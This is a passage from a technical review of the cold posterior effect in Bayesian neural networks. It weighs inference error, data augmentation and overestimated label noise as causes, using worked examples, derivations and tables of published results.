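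But chains can also get stuck in regions that are not copies of each other. A reply in the thread *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?* on the forum for the statistics software Stan interprets the large values as a sign that HMC failed to find paths between basins. Good predictions don't rule this out, since *Challenges in Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) reports highly accurate predictions from chains that had not converged to the posterior over the weights.

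Lucius Bushnaq makes a more specific objection to the HMC study in an online post, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, written about four years after the study. He believes that neural networks generalize because simple functions correspond to far more weight settings than complex ones do. On this view, Bayesian averaging should do at least as well as SGD, but he reads the paper as finding that it does worse. He guesses that the chains jumped rapidly from basin to basin instead of spending more time in the large basins that contain simple solutions. He argues that agreement between the chains' predictions would not reveal this, because the posterior is a distribution over weights.

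Bushnaq's starting point is mistaken, at least for ordinary test data, where HMC beat SGD. HMC did worse only on corrupted data. His proposed mechanism is also doubtful. If a correct HMC chain moves freely between two basins, the accept-or-reject step ensures that over time it visits each in proportion to its posterior probability, which already accounts for the basin's volume. More likely, each chain stays near the region it reached first. In that case, nobody has measured how much probability the different regions hold, and Bushnaq is right that agreement between predictions is no substitute for that measurement.

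Even so, his objection would not restore the cold posterior effect. If the chains missed large basins of simple functions that generalize well, the exact average at T = 1 should predict even better than the HMC average did. The result would be in doubt only if the chains had missed large regions that predict badly. The three chains' predictions mostly matched, which makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

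### Why mean-field inference can need cooling

The case for approximation error is much stronger for mean-field variational inference, because a proof supports it. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, by Odgers, Riegler, Swaroop and Fortuin, studies linear regression with a correct prior and likelihood, where the exact posterior has a formula. The paper proves that mean-field predictions are on average too uncertain for inputs distributed like the training data, although statisticians usually describe mean-field inference as overconfident.

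An example with two weights shows how this happens. Let the output be $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ plus noise with variance 1, and give each weight a prior variance of 1. The training set has ten points, and each input is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). These data tell us a lot about the sum $\theta_1+\theta_2$ and nothing about the difference $\theta_1-\theta_2$. The inverse of the posterior covariance is the prior's contribution plus the data's contribution:

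$$\Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}10&10\\10&10\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}11&10\\10&11\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{21}\begin{pmatrix}11&-10\\-10&11\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each weight on its own has a variance of 11/21, or about 0.52. But the two weights are strongly negatively correlated, so if one is too high the other is probably too low, and the errors nearly cancel in the sum. At the input (1, 1), the exact variance of the predicted function is only 2/21, or about 0.095.

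Mean-field inference can't represent this correlation. The best independent Gaussians have the right means, but each variance is 1 divided by the matching diagonal entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$, or 1/11. The true variance is 0.52, so the approximation looks overconfident about each weight. But because it treats the errors in the weights as independent, they don't cancel, and the variance at (1, 1) is 1/11 + 1/11, or about 0.18, nearly twice the exact value.

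Full tempering multiplies the mean-field variances by T and leaves the means alone, so we can solve for the temperature that gives the exact variance:

| Test input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance, T = 1 | Temperature that matches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), along the data | 0.095 | 0.182 | 0.52 |
| (1, −1), at right angles to the data | 2 | 0.182 | 11 |

Cooling the mean-field posterior to T = 0.52 reproduces the exact predictions for inputs like the training data. At (1, −1), where the data carry no information, the mean-field posterior is far too confident and we would have to warm it to T = 11, so no single temperature corrects both predictions.

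The general proof is short. For $n$ training points, $P$ weights, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and prior variance $1/\alpha$, the average variance of the predicted function over the training inputs is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(P-\alpha\times\text{sum of the weight variances}\big).$$

The formula holds for both the exact posterior and the mean-field approximation. In the example, it gives an average predictive variance of (2 − 22/21)/10 ≈ 0.095 for the exact posterior and (2 − 2/11)/10 ≈ 0.18 for the approximation. Mean-field inference never overestimates the sum of the weight variances, so it never underestimates the average predictive variance. Its overconfidence about the weights therefore makes it underconfident about its predictions.

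Lowering the weight λ on the KL term to 0.5, instead of using full tempering, also gives the exact variance at (1, 1). But λ changes the balance between the data and the prior, so it also moves the mean. The exact posterior mean of the sum is 20/21 of the least-squares estimate, while λ = 0.5 gives 40/41. Odgers and colleagues therefore prefer full tempering when the aim is to match the exact posterior.

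The problem gets much worse with more weights. Suppose the model has 1,024 weights, but the data still inform us about only one direction and reduce the variance there to 1/21 of the prior variance. Each mean-field variance is then 1024/1044 of the prior variance, or about 98%, so it barely reflects the data. The matching temperature falls to about 0.05.

In simulations with 1,024 weights, averaged over 10,000 repetitions, Odgers and colleagues found that mean-field inference at T = 1 predicted far worse than the MAP estimate. Cooling too much harmed predictions less than cooling too little, because the exact variance was much closer to zero than to the prior variance. They also tested regression on real datasets with 500 fixed nonlinear features, where they could still compute the exact posterior. For test inputs like the training data, the temperature that best matched the exact predictions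 was below 1 on every dataset and by every measure they used. For inputs from a different range, the best temperature was always higher, and often above 1.

Their evidence for neural networks is preliminary. They fitted a one-dimensional sine curve with two mean-field networks. The network with 512 units per layer gave considerably less certain predictions around the data than the one with 16. Wenzel and colleagues had also found lower optimal temperatures in larger networks, but they used SG-MCMC, which does not force the weights to be independent.

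It is also unclear how much of an accuracy gain this mechanism can explain. In linear regression, cooling improves the log score but leaves the squared error of the central prediction unchanged, whereas the original complaint about T = 1 included a large gap in accuracy. Cooling can change a neural network's central prediction, so the mechanism could contribute there, but the theorem does not cover that case.

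### Seven approximations compared

Cheng and colleagues, including Odgers and Fortuin, tested whether the choice of approximation changes the cold posterior effect in real networks. They used small convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they combined seven approximation methods with four families of prior and lowered the temperature from 1 to $10^{-7}$ using full tempering, with three random seeds per setting. They did not use data augmentation.

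Two of the methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON, are mean-field variational methods. A third, the linearized Laplace approximation, trains a network to the MAP estimate, fits a Gaussian there using the curvature of the loss, and treats the network's output as linear in the weights near that estimate. The other four train several networks together and keep them from all converging to the same solution. Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) and Wasserstein gradient descent (WGD) push the networks' weights apart, and a variant of each pushes their outputs apart instead.

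| Method | Response to cooling | Performance overall |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop, IVON | Pronounced improvement | Weakest, even at their best temperatures |
| Linearized Laplace | Mixed | Good log-likelihood, poor calibration |
| SVGD, WGD | Weak | Often as good as SGD or better |
| SVGD and WGD on outputs | Slight | Often as good as SGD or better |

The mean-field rows are consistent with the linear theory. The lower rows are harder to interpret. A handful of networks can't represent much of the spread around each peak of the posterior, and that spread is a large part of what temperature controls. So a method might respond weakly to cooling because it captures the posterior well, or because it would represent the posterior in the same way at almost any temperature. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations without an exact posterior for comparison.

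Cheng and colleagues tried Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors, which differ mainly in how readily they allow very large weights, and the accuracy curves mostly overlapped. (The Laplace approximation ran only with the priors that its software supported.) However, they fixed each prior's hyperparameters and didn't tune its scale, so their result is weak evidence on whether the choice between a variance of 1 and 1/40 explains the disagreement over IMDB. They also had a limited budget for tuning the methods and selected settings by validation accuracy, which may have worsened the log-likelihood and calibration results.

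An inaccurate inference method can also hide the influence of the prior. If mean-field inference distorts the posterior badly enough, a better prior may not improve the predictions. In earlier experiments with SG-MCMC, heavy-tailed priors could reduce the cold posterior effect, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that the importance of the prior may depend on the inference method.

### Cooling can help exact inference too

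Approximation error is enough to produce a cold posterior effect, but it isn't necessary. The effect can occur in linear regression with an exact posterior if, for example, the modeller assumes a noise variance of 1 when the true value is 0.25. The posterior is then wider than it would be under the true variance, and cooling improves the expected log score by narrowing it. The same can happen in a Gaussian process with an exact posterior.

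The HMC study also contains a hint of this. In an appendix, Izmailov and colleagues report that cooling the HMC posterior improved predictions on noisy MNIST images, although T = 1 had given the best accuracy on IMDB.

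## Data augmentation as the cause

On CIFAR-10, turning off data augmentation removed the cold posterior effect even when the sampler stayed the same. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the examples. A photo of a cat still shows a cat after a left-right flip or a shift of a few pixels, so the training code makes these changes at random and keeps the label. Wenzel and colleagues used flips and shifts of up to four pixels in each direction on CIFAR-10, which gives every photo two orientations and 9 × 9 = 81 possible shifts, or 162 versions.

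Bayes' rule has no obvious place for these versions. The likelihood has one factor per labelled example, and people labelled only the 50,000 original photos. Treating all 8.1 million versions as separate examples would assume that someone had looked at each one and labelled it independently. Nabarro, Ganev and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, add that some augmentations, such as rotation within a narrow range of angles, have infinitely many versions, and counting each of them would make the prior irrelevant. Leaving the versions out would ignore the knowledge that a small shift doesn't change what a photo shows. In practice, researchers replace the original photo with a random version in the code and change nothing else.

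### Turning augmentation on and off

The most direct evidence comes from an appendix to *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, where Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 with and without data augmentation. They also tried replacing batch normalization with filter response normalization, which normalizes each image separately.

| Augmentation | Normalization | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Cross-entropy, T = 1 | Cross-entropy, T = 0.1 |
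|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Batch | 87.46% | 91.12% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| On | Filter response | 85.47% | 89.63% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Off | Batch | 86.93% | 85.20% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Off | Filter response | 84.27% | 80.84% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling raises accuracy by about four points with data augmentation, under either normalization, but lowers it by two to three points without augmentation. Normalization therefore can't be what determines whether cooling helps.

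Augmentation improves accuracy much more with a cooled posterior than with the Bayes posterior. Depending on the normalization, the gain is only 0.5 or 1.2 points at T = 1 (the Bayes posterior), compared with 5.9 or 8.8 points at T = 0.1.

The table covers only two temperatures, so milder cooling might still give a small benefit. The results also differ from those in the original paper, where the network without augmentation or batch normalization still gained a little accuracy from cooling. The large effect disappears in both papers.

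In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues found the same pattern on a second dataset. They ran the same sampler on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, which has about 73,000 training photos of house numbers. They used a ResNet-20 with a prior variance of 1, six temperatures between 0.001 and 1, and three random seeds. On both datasets, T = 1 was at or near the optimum without augmentation, but a colder posterior was better with it.

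The SVHN recipe changed the contrast and brightness of the photos and shifted them, but did not flip them, so the effect doesn't depend on one particular set of augmentations. The SVHN runs with and without augmentation had the same length and step sizes. The CIFAR-10 comparison is less exact because the run with augmentation lasted 500 epochs and the run without it lasted 1,500.

### What the sampler samples under augmentation

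Kapoor and colleagues worked out why augmentation might have this effect. Suppose each photo $x_i$ has $K$ versions, $t_1(x_i),\dots,t_K(x_i)$, and the code picks one at random whenever it uses the photo. If it picks version $j$, the photo contributes $\nabla\log p(y_i\mid t_j(x_i),\theta)$ to the gradient of the log likelihood. Averaged over the random choice, the contribution is

$$\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\nabla\log p(y_i\mid t_j(x_i),\theta)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\nabla\log\Big[p(y_i\mid t_j(x_i),\theta)^{1/K}\Big].$$

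When the steps are tiny, the random choices average out and the walk follows this mean gradient. Adding up the photos and including the prior gives the logarithm of the distribution that SG-MCMC approaches at T = 1:

$$\log p_{\text{aug}}(\theta\mid\mathcal D)=\text{constant}+\log p(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log p(y_i\mid t_j(x_i),\theta).$$

The sum includes all $K$ versions of every photo, each with a weight of $1/K$, which is equivalent to raising each version's likelihood to the power $1/K$. This tempers the likelihood at temperature $K$ on a dataset of $Kn$ examples. A nominal temperature of 1 is therefore warm for the augmented dataset, and cooling the likelihood to $T = 1/K$ cancels the warming. Kapoor and colleagues show that variational inference has the same target.

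Suppose one photo of a cat has K = 10 versions. Network A gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.9 on every version, and network B gives it 0.6. If the versions were ten separate examples, the photo would favor A over B by $(0.9/0.6)^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. Under $p_{\text{aug}}$ it favors A by only 1.5 to 1, and cooling the likelihood to T = 1/10 restores the ratio to 58 to 1.

The right ratio depends on how much information the versions add. If all ten are copies of the unchanged photo, they add none, so 1.5 to 1 is correct and T = 1/10 would count one label ten times. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that T = 1/K is the right correction only if the network's predictions on the K versions are completely independent.

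They built that independent case with a Gaussian process whose outputs at distant inputs are unrelated, and made each copy by shifting a point very far away. The copies then give no information about the function near the original point, and the original gets only $1/K$ of its proper weight. For example, suppose the function's value at that point has prior mean 0 and variance 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and the observed value is 1. Without augmentation, the posterior mean is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With K = 10, raising the likelihood to the power 1/10 has the same effect as increasing the noise variance to 1. The posterior mean falls to 0.5, so the model attributes half of a fairly precise measurement to noise.

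Kapoor and colleagues found a similar loss of fit in a neural network on a small classification problem. They took points from two intertwined spirals, made four copies of each by reflection, and sampled from $p_{\text{aug}}$ with full-batch HMC. Augmentation made the network fit the training points worse, and likelihood tempering at T = 0.1 gave a perfect fit. Crude sampling is unlikely to explain this, since they used HMC. But T = 0.1 is colder than 1/K = 0.25, and the fit was imperfect even before augmentation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the factor of $K$.

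On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, they compared augmentation recipes and looked for the temperature with the best test log-likelihood:

| Augmentation | Approximate K | 1/K | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical flips | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Crops, with or without flips | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| AugMix, a very diverse mixture of distortions | Very large | Near 0 | 0.0001 or below |

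The derivation predicts this order. For flips and crops, the best temperatures are also no colder than 1/K, as expected if the versions of a photo are partly redundant.

Ordinary training is largely unaffected by this problem. SGD with augmentation minimizes the same average over versions, but multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum. The factor $1/K$ affects SGD only through the balance with weight decay, which researchers tune anyway. But at T = 1, the same factor also determines how far the sampler strays from the best-fitting weights. This helps explain why SGD outperformed the Bayesian average by so much in the original experiment, where both used augmentation.

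A more general result connects cooling with underfitting. Yijie Zhang's thesis, *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), uses the fact that under likelihood tempering with $\lambda=1/T$,

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb E_\theta\big[-\log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\big]=-\operatorname{Var}_\theta\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\big]\le 0,$$

where the mean and variance are over the tempered posterior. Cooling therefore always lowers the average training loss. If it lowers the test loss too, then the T = 1 posterior was fitting both sets of data more loosely than it could have, which is how the thesis defines underfitting.

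This is nearly true by definition, but it narrows the possible causes, because a misspecified model can also overfit, in which case cooling would not help. The thesis reports that augmentation strengthens the cold posterior effect by making the posterior underfit more. Kapoor and colleagues likewise found that augmentation worsened the fit to the original CIFAR-10 training photos over a wide range of temperatures.

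### How much a copy is worth

Between identical and independent copies, the right temperature depends on how much the copies overlap. Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, solved a simple case exactly. The task is to estimate an unknown mean from measurements with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The augmentation makes $B$ copies of each measurement and adds fresh noise of variance $\sigma_\eta^2$ to each copy. If the copies of one measurement share a total weight of one example, as they do in ordinary SG-MCMC, the tempered posterior matches the correct one at

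$$T=\frac{\sigma^2+\sigma_\eta^2/B}{\sigma^2+\sigma_\eta^2}.$$

The numerator is the variance of the average of one measurement's $B$ copies. The denominator is the variance of a single copy, which is what the uncorrected method assumes for the whole group. Averaging removes most of the added noise, and the uncorrected method ignores this. With $B=10$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the formula gives:

| Variance of the added noise | Best temperature | Effective number of copies |
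|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical copies) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| Very large | 0.1 | 10 |

The last column is $1/T$, which Bachmann and colleagues call the effective sample size of the augmentations. They describe the optimal posteriors as hot because they count every augmented copy as a full example and then warm the posterior by a factor between 1 and $B$. Dividing that factor by $B$ gives the cold temperatures above.

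The formula also shows that the copies never overwhelm the prior, even when there are infinitely many. As $B$ grows, the weight that the correct posterior gives each measurement approaches $1/\sigma^2$, the weight of the original measurement. But adding noise to a measurement adds no information about the mean, so the theorem shows how to count copies, not why augmentation improves predictions.

In regression, the overlap depends on how much the true function changes under augmentation. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the true function's value at an input and its value at the augmented copy. Bachmann and colleagues show that the errors on two copies of one example have correlation

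$$\frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\sigma_\epsilon^2+\operatorname{Var}(\delta)},$$

where $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the noise variance of the labels. If augmentation never changes the function's value, $\operatorname{Var}(\delta)$ is 0, the correlation is 1, and the copies count as one example. For correlations strictly between 0 and 1, they prove that a single temperature reduces the error in the likelihood but can't in general remove it.

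This theory predicts that a network already unaffected by rotations should learn little from rotated copies, so adding them should hardly change its best temperature. Bachmann and colleagues tested this with group convolutions, which are layers with a built-in response to flips and quarter-turn rotations. They compared an ordinary ResNet-20 with a version that used these layers and had roughly the same number of weights.

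With only flips and crops, the two networks had similar best temperatures. Adding quarter-turn rotations made the ordinary network's best temperature much colder but barely changed that of the network with group convolutions. The researchers then built a smaller network that was almost completely insensitive to flips and quarter turns, and used only those as augmentation. It performed nearly as well at T = 1 as at its best temperature. When they added a random rotation of 10°, to which the network was sensitive, cooling again clearly improved performance.

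This experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than the on/off comparisons, because turning augmentation off changes the data, the difficulty of the task and the final accuracy together. Here the same change to the augmentation shifted the best temperature for one network but not the other, as the theory predicted. The experiment still does not test the theory directly, because it varied the invariance of the network, while the formula concerns the invariance of the true function.

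Bachmann and colleagues also found the same best temperature whether they tempered the whole posterior or only the likelihood. They take this as a sign that the likelihood, not the prior over weights, is central to the effect under augmentation.

### Valid likelihoods and the persistence of the effect

Nabarro and colleagues raise the main objection to this explanation. Izmailov and colleagues had argued that random augmentation leaves no valid likelihood. If this caused the cold posterior effect, a valid likelihood for augmented data should remove it, so Nabarro and colleagues constructed several such likelihoods.

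A valid likelihood must give the possible labels of a photo probabilities that add up to 1, or at least to the same constant for every photo. Ordinary augmentation doesn't meet this requirement because it averages the log probabilities over versions of each photo, which amounts to taking geometric means. Suppose a photo has two versions, and the network gives "cat" and "dog" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on one and 0.5 and 0.5 on the other. The geometric means are 0.67 for "cat" and 0.22 for "dog". They add up to 0.89, and the total would be different for another photo.

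Nabarro and colleagues instead averaged the network's output over the versions first and computed the probability of the label afterwards. They did this in two ways:

$$p_{\text{prob}}(y\mid x,\theta)=\mathbb E_{x'}\big[\operatorname{softmax}_y f(x',\theta)\big],\qquad p_{\text{logit}}(y\mid x,\theta)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\,\mathbb E_{x'}\big[f(x',\theta)\big].$$

Here $x'$ is a random version of $x$, $f$ is the network's vector of raw scores (logits), and softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Both formulas give one valid factor per photo, no matter how many versions the photo has.

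Averaging a network's scores over augmented versions of an input can give a very different prediction from averaging its probabilities. If the scores for two classes are (10, −10) on one version and (−1, 1) on another, the average scores are (4.5, −4.5), which give the first class a probability of 0.9999. Averaging the probabilities gives it only 0.56. Averaging probabilities therefore penalizes the network more for inconsistent answers across versions.

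Averaging exactly over the full range of flips and shifts, the "full orbit", would take too much computation, so the researchers drew eight versions at a time. This gives a lower bound on the log likelihood that tightens with more versions. In the "finite orbit" setting, they fixed eight augmentations before training and used the same eight for testing, so they could compute the likelihood exactly.

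The experiment used SG-MCMC with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, running 60 cycles of 50 epochs and averaging 300 networks. The cold posterior effect was minimal without augmentation and clear with ordinary augmentation. It was also present with three of the four new likelihoods, including the one that averaged probabilities over a finite orbit, where the likelihood was exact. Averaging probabilities over the full orbit gave the best results of all, at T = 0.001. The fourth likelihood, which averaged logits over a finite orbit, showed no effect, but its predictions were the worst by a wide margin.

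Nabarro and colleagues conclude that the invalid likelihood can't be the whole explanation, which their exact finite-orbit result supports well. They then go further and tentatively suggest that the *absence* of the effect without augmentation is the artifact, a result of using the wrong model. They reason that augmentation improves predictions, so a model with augmentation is probably closer to the truth.

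Kapoor and colleagues reply that a valid likelihood can still describe the data poorly. The people who labelled CIFAR-10 looked at one photo at a time and did not average their judgment over 162 shifted versions of it. Bachmann and colleagues object that the new likelihoods treat the augmented versions as hidden causes of the observed photo, although the versions are actually made from the photo.

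Another, simpler reason to expect the effect to survive is that the new likelihood is almost the same as the old one for a network that gives similar answers on all versions of a photo. If the probabilities of the correct label on two versions are 0.9 and 0.8, their ordinary average is 0.850 and their geometric mean is 0.849. The ordinary average is never smaller than the geometric mean, so averaging probabilities, if anything, penalizes the network less for getting one version wrong. If the old posterior fitted the data too loosely, the new one should as well. The result is therefore evidence against invalidity as the cause, but it is consistent with the underfitting explanation.

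The argument about model misspecification is weaker. The theorem that T = 1 is optimal assumes a correct model, and correcting a model in one respect can move its best temperature further from 1. Augmentation adds true information about photos, but the likelihood can still give that information too little weight.

The underfitting explanation would be stronger if T = 1 turned out to be best under a likelihood that counts the copies correctly. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a candidate that uses the ordinary likelihood for the original photo and adds a term rewarding consistent predictions across the $K$ versions. But their samplers worked poorly with it, and it gave no significant benefit over simple tempering.

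### Whether augmentation is sufficient or necessary

With SG-MCMC and the usual recipes for image classification, augmentation is enough to produce the effect. Turning it on made a colder posterior perform better on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and several research groups have reproduced the CIFAR-10 result. But in experiments by Kapoor and colleagues, the optimum stayed at T = 1 with flips alone, and very close to T = 1 with augmentations that the network was already invariant to.

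The cold posterior effect can occur without data augmentation. Mean-field inference needed cooling without it, and so did SG-MCMC on small random subsets of SVHN. The original IMDB result would be another example, but later reruns failed to reproduce it. Kapoor and colleagues accept that other causes exist, but maintain that augmentation accounts for the vast majority of practical cases. That seems fair for image classifiers sampled with SG-MCMC, but much less so for variational methods.

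Cheng and colleagues, summarizing the dispute in 2026, cite the valid likelihoods as a sign that augmentation alone does not explain the cold posterior effect. That conclusion is right for the effect as a whole, but cases where the effect appears without any augmentation are better evidence for it. All four valid likelihoods included augmentation, and three of them showed the effect, while the same experiments found almost no effect without augmentation.

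The size of the best temperature is harder to explain. Even if all 162 flipped and shifted versions of a photo were independent, they would justify cooling only to about T = 0.006. Averaging probabilities over the full orbit worked best at T = 0.001, although that likelihood already counts each photo once and has no factor of $1/K$ to cancel. Kapoor and colleagues also removed the effect with augmentation still on, using a Dirichlet model that assumes very little noise in the training labels.

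## Overestimated label noise as the cause

The Dirichlet model that removed the effect under augmentation comes from a broader explanation based on label noise. Label noise for a photo is the chance that a second person would label it differently, and it is the main kind of aleatoric uncertainty in image classification. According to this explanation, standard Bayesian classifiers assume much noisier labels than benchmark datasets contain, so each label counts as weak evidence at T = 1. Cooling gives the labels more weight. Augmentation makes the problem worse by softening the likelihood, but the problem can exist without augmentation.

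In regression, the modeller sets the expected noise with a variance parameter. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a standard classifier has no such parameter. Someone who knows that every label is right would normally use the same likelihood and prior as someone who knows that a fifth are wrong. Yet the classifier should bend the boundary between classes around an odd training point if every label is right, and should probably ignore that point if a fifth are wrong.

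The labels of CIFAR-10 are unusually clean. Aitchison notes that the student labellers were paid by the hour, so they gained nothing by rushing, and that they were told to leave out doubtful pictures. Alex Krizhevsky, who published the dataset, then checked every label. For a later dataset, CIFAR-10H, about 50 people relabelled each of the 10,000 test pictures. They were unanimous on almost half of the pictures, and on more than three-quarters, at most two people disagreed with the majority.

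### The wrong noise level with exact inference

The simplest demonstration uses Gaussian-process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula, instead of a neural network. In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) drew a true function from the prior and measured it at 100 points with noise of standard deviation 0.1. They then fitted the data three times, assuming a noise standard deviation of 1, 0.1 or 0.01. The best temperature was below 1 when they overestimated the noise, exactly 1 when they had it right, and above 1 when they underestimated it. Faulty sampling, data augmentation, or a bad prior over functions can't explain this result.

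This result resembles the neural-network case less than it seems to, because tempering in this regression scales the whole predictive variance, including the noise expected in a new measurement. Suppose the data determine the function well, so that its posterior variance is only 0.02, while the assumed noise variance is 1. The predictive variance is then 1.02, and a low temperature can shrink all of it. In a Bayesian neural network, cooling narrows only the distribution over weights, and each sampled network still predicts with the original likelihood. The same procedure here would reduce 1.02 to 1 at best. The experiment reproduces the direction of the effect, but most of the gain comes from shrinking the noise variance, which the neural-network experiments don't do.

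Adlam and colleagues also tried classification, with a Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network with two hidden layers. They trained it on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, and temperatures below 1 improved both accuracy and log-likelihood. They describe no data augmentation, so the cold posterior effect seems to occur on CIFAR-10 without it. However, the posterior for classification has no exact formula, so they had to sample from it, and inaccurate inference is again a possible cause.

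They also proposed measuring how much label noise a model assumes by computing the probability that two labels for the same input differ. In a simplified two-class model whose scores varied widely, this probability was 2% at T = 1 and about 0.4% at T = 0.01.

### Curation as repeated labelling

Aitchison's theory explains why cooling might be the correct response to clean labels. Suppose the makers of a dataset show each photo to $S$ people, who label it independently, and keep the photo only if all of them agree. If a network with weights $\theta$ describes how a single person labels, then

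$$P(\text{all } S \text{ people choose } y\mid x,\theta)=p(y\mid x,\theta)^S.$$

This is likelihood tempering at $T = 1/S$. Take $S = 3$ and a photo that everyone labelled "cat". Network A gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while network B gives them 0.6 and 0.4:

| | One person says "cat" | All three say "cat" | All three say "dog" | They disagree and discard the photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
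| A | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.001 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.064 | 0.72 |

A single label favors A over B by 1.5 to 1, and the consensus favors A by about 3.4 to 1. Much of the extra evidence comes from the photo being in the dataset at all. The photo had a 73% chance of being kept under A but only a 28% chance under B, so its inclusion alone favors A by 2.6 to 1.

Real cold posteriors differ from this model in two ways. First, the full likelihood includes the discarded photos, which nobody has, and these lower the likelihood of networks that are confident everywhere. Second, the predictions differ if the makers curated the test set in the same way. For a photo that survived curation, network A implies that the label is "cat" with probability 0.729/0.730, or 0.9986, but researchers normally use A's original output of 0.9. Aitchison therefore expects the best temperature to be near $1/S$ but not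 equal to it.

In his simulations, with 50 points and a Gaussian-process classifier, the best temperature depended strongly on whether the test data included the points discarded during curation. T = 1 was best when he trained and tested with the full curation likelihood, including the discarded points. It was still about the best when he trained in the ordinary way on the surviving points but tested on the discarded ones too. When he left the discarded points out of both training and testing, as standard benchmarks do, the best temperature fell roughly as $1/S$.

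### Tests with human and simulated labellers

Aitchison tested the theory on Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images, each classified by about 50 volunteers. He compared 12,500 random images with the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most, using 2,500 from each set for training and the rest for testing. Lowering the temperature improved performance on both sets, but much more on the high-agreement images, where the log-likelihood and test error changed by a factor of about three, compared with about 20% on the random images.

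This fits the theory, and the amount of data can't be the reason because both versions are the same size. Both versions used random rotations as augmentation, though, so the experiment shows that clean labels strengthen the effect but not whether they can cause it alone.

Aitchison then trained a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10H images, using either the single original label for each image or all of its roughly 50 labels. The cold posterior effect was very large with single labels and nearly disappeared with all of them. One objection is that 50 labels make the likelihood about 50 times as strong, which is almost the same as cooling to T = 1/50. Aitchison accepts this but replies that a Bayesian should use all the available data, and that doing so removes the need for cooling.

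Noci and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, with changes that separate the information in the human labels from the weight they add to the likelihood. They took single labels, smoothed them slightly by a fixed rule, and multiplied the likelihood by 50. This also eliminated the effect, without any information from the extra labellers. When they sampled fewer labels per picture, the effect appeared with five or fewer, but with ten or more the best temperature was 1 or higher. The number of labellers therefore does not determine the best temperature. They also found that Aitchison's code used augmentation, and they used it in their own version. Some of the weight that the extra labels supplied may have replaced weight that augmentation had removed.

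For a more controlled test, Noci and colleagues replaced the human labelers with a neural network. They split the SVHN house-number photos into two parts and trained a small classifier on one part. The classifier was overconfident, so they had to flatten its output probabilities. For each photo in the other part, they drew $S$ labels at random from the flattened probabilities and kept the photo only if all $S$ agreed. They then ran SG-MCMC on the remaining photos for several values of $S$.

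When they curated only the training set, there was no cold posterior effect. It appeared only when they curated the test set too, which matches Aitchison's simulations. (The paper's list of settings marks augmentation as switched on for these runs. That is puzzling, because augmentation by itself produced the effect on SVHN elsewhere in the paper.)

The dependence on the test set makes sense because cooling favors networks that give confident answers. Confidence does little harm to the test score when the makers of the test set have removed the ambiguous photos, but it does a lot of harm when a network gives 0.99 probability to a label that only 60% of people would choose. If this mechanism were the main one, cold posteriors would help less on uncurated photos than they do on the benchmarks.

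Results on real benchmarks are the strongest evidence against curation as the main cause. CIFAR-10 and SVHN both have curated training and test sets, so they meet the condition under which the effect appeared in simulation. Yet without augmentation, T = 1 was at or near the best temperature on both. The curation theory also predicts the same best temperature for every random subset of a dataset, since the subset went through the same curation, but on SVHN the effect grew as the subsets shrank.

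In his remaining test, Aitchison added noise to the CIFAR-10 labels. The cold posterior effect faded as the noise increased and eventually reversed. He takes this as evidence that a bad prior over weights is not the cause, because label noise should not affect whether the prior is right. But many explanations predict the same result. If the T = 1 posterior fits the labels too loosely for any reason, adding wrong labels will make a loose fit more appropriate.

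### How much one label counts

Kapoor and colleagues make the assumption about noise explicit without any story about labellers. For one training photo, let $f=(f_1,\dots,f_C)$ be the network's probabilities for the $C$ classes. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over such lists of probabilities, with density proportional to

$$f_1^{\alpha_1-1}\times f_2^{\alpha_2-1}\times\cdots\times f_C^{\alpha_C-1}.$$

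The average of $f_c$ under this distribution is $\alpha_c$ divided by the sum of all the $\alpha$'s. If every $\alpha$ is 1, the density is uniform. Observing the label $y$ multiplies the density by $f_y$, which raises $\alpha_y$ from 1 to 2. With likelihood tempering it multiplies the density by $f_y^{1/T}$ instead, which raises $\alpha_y$ to $1+1/T$. The expected confidence in the observed label is therefore

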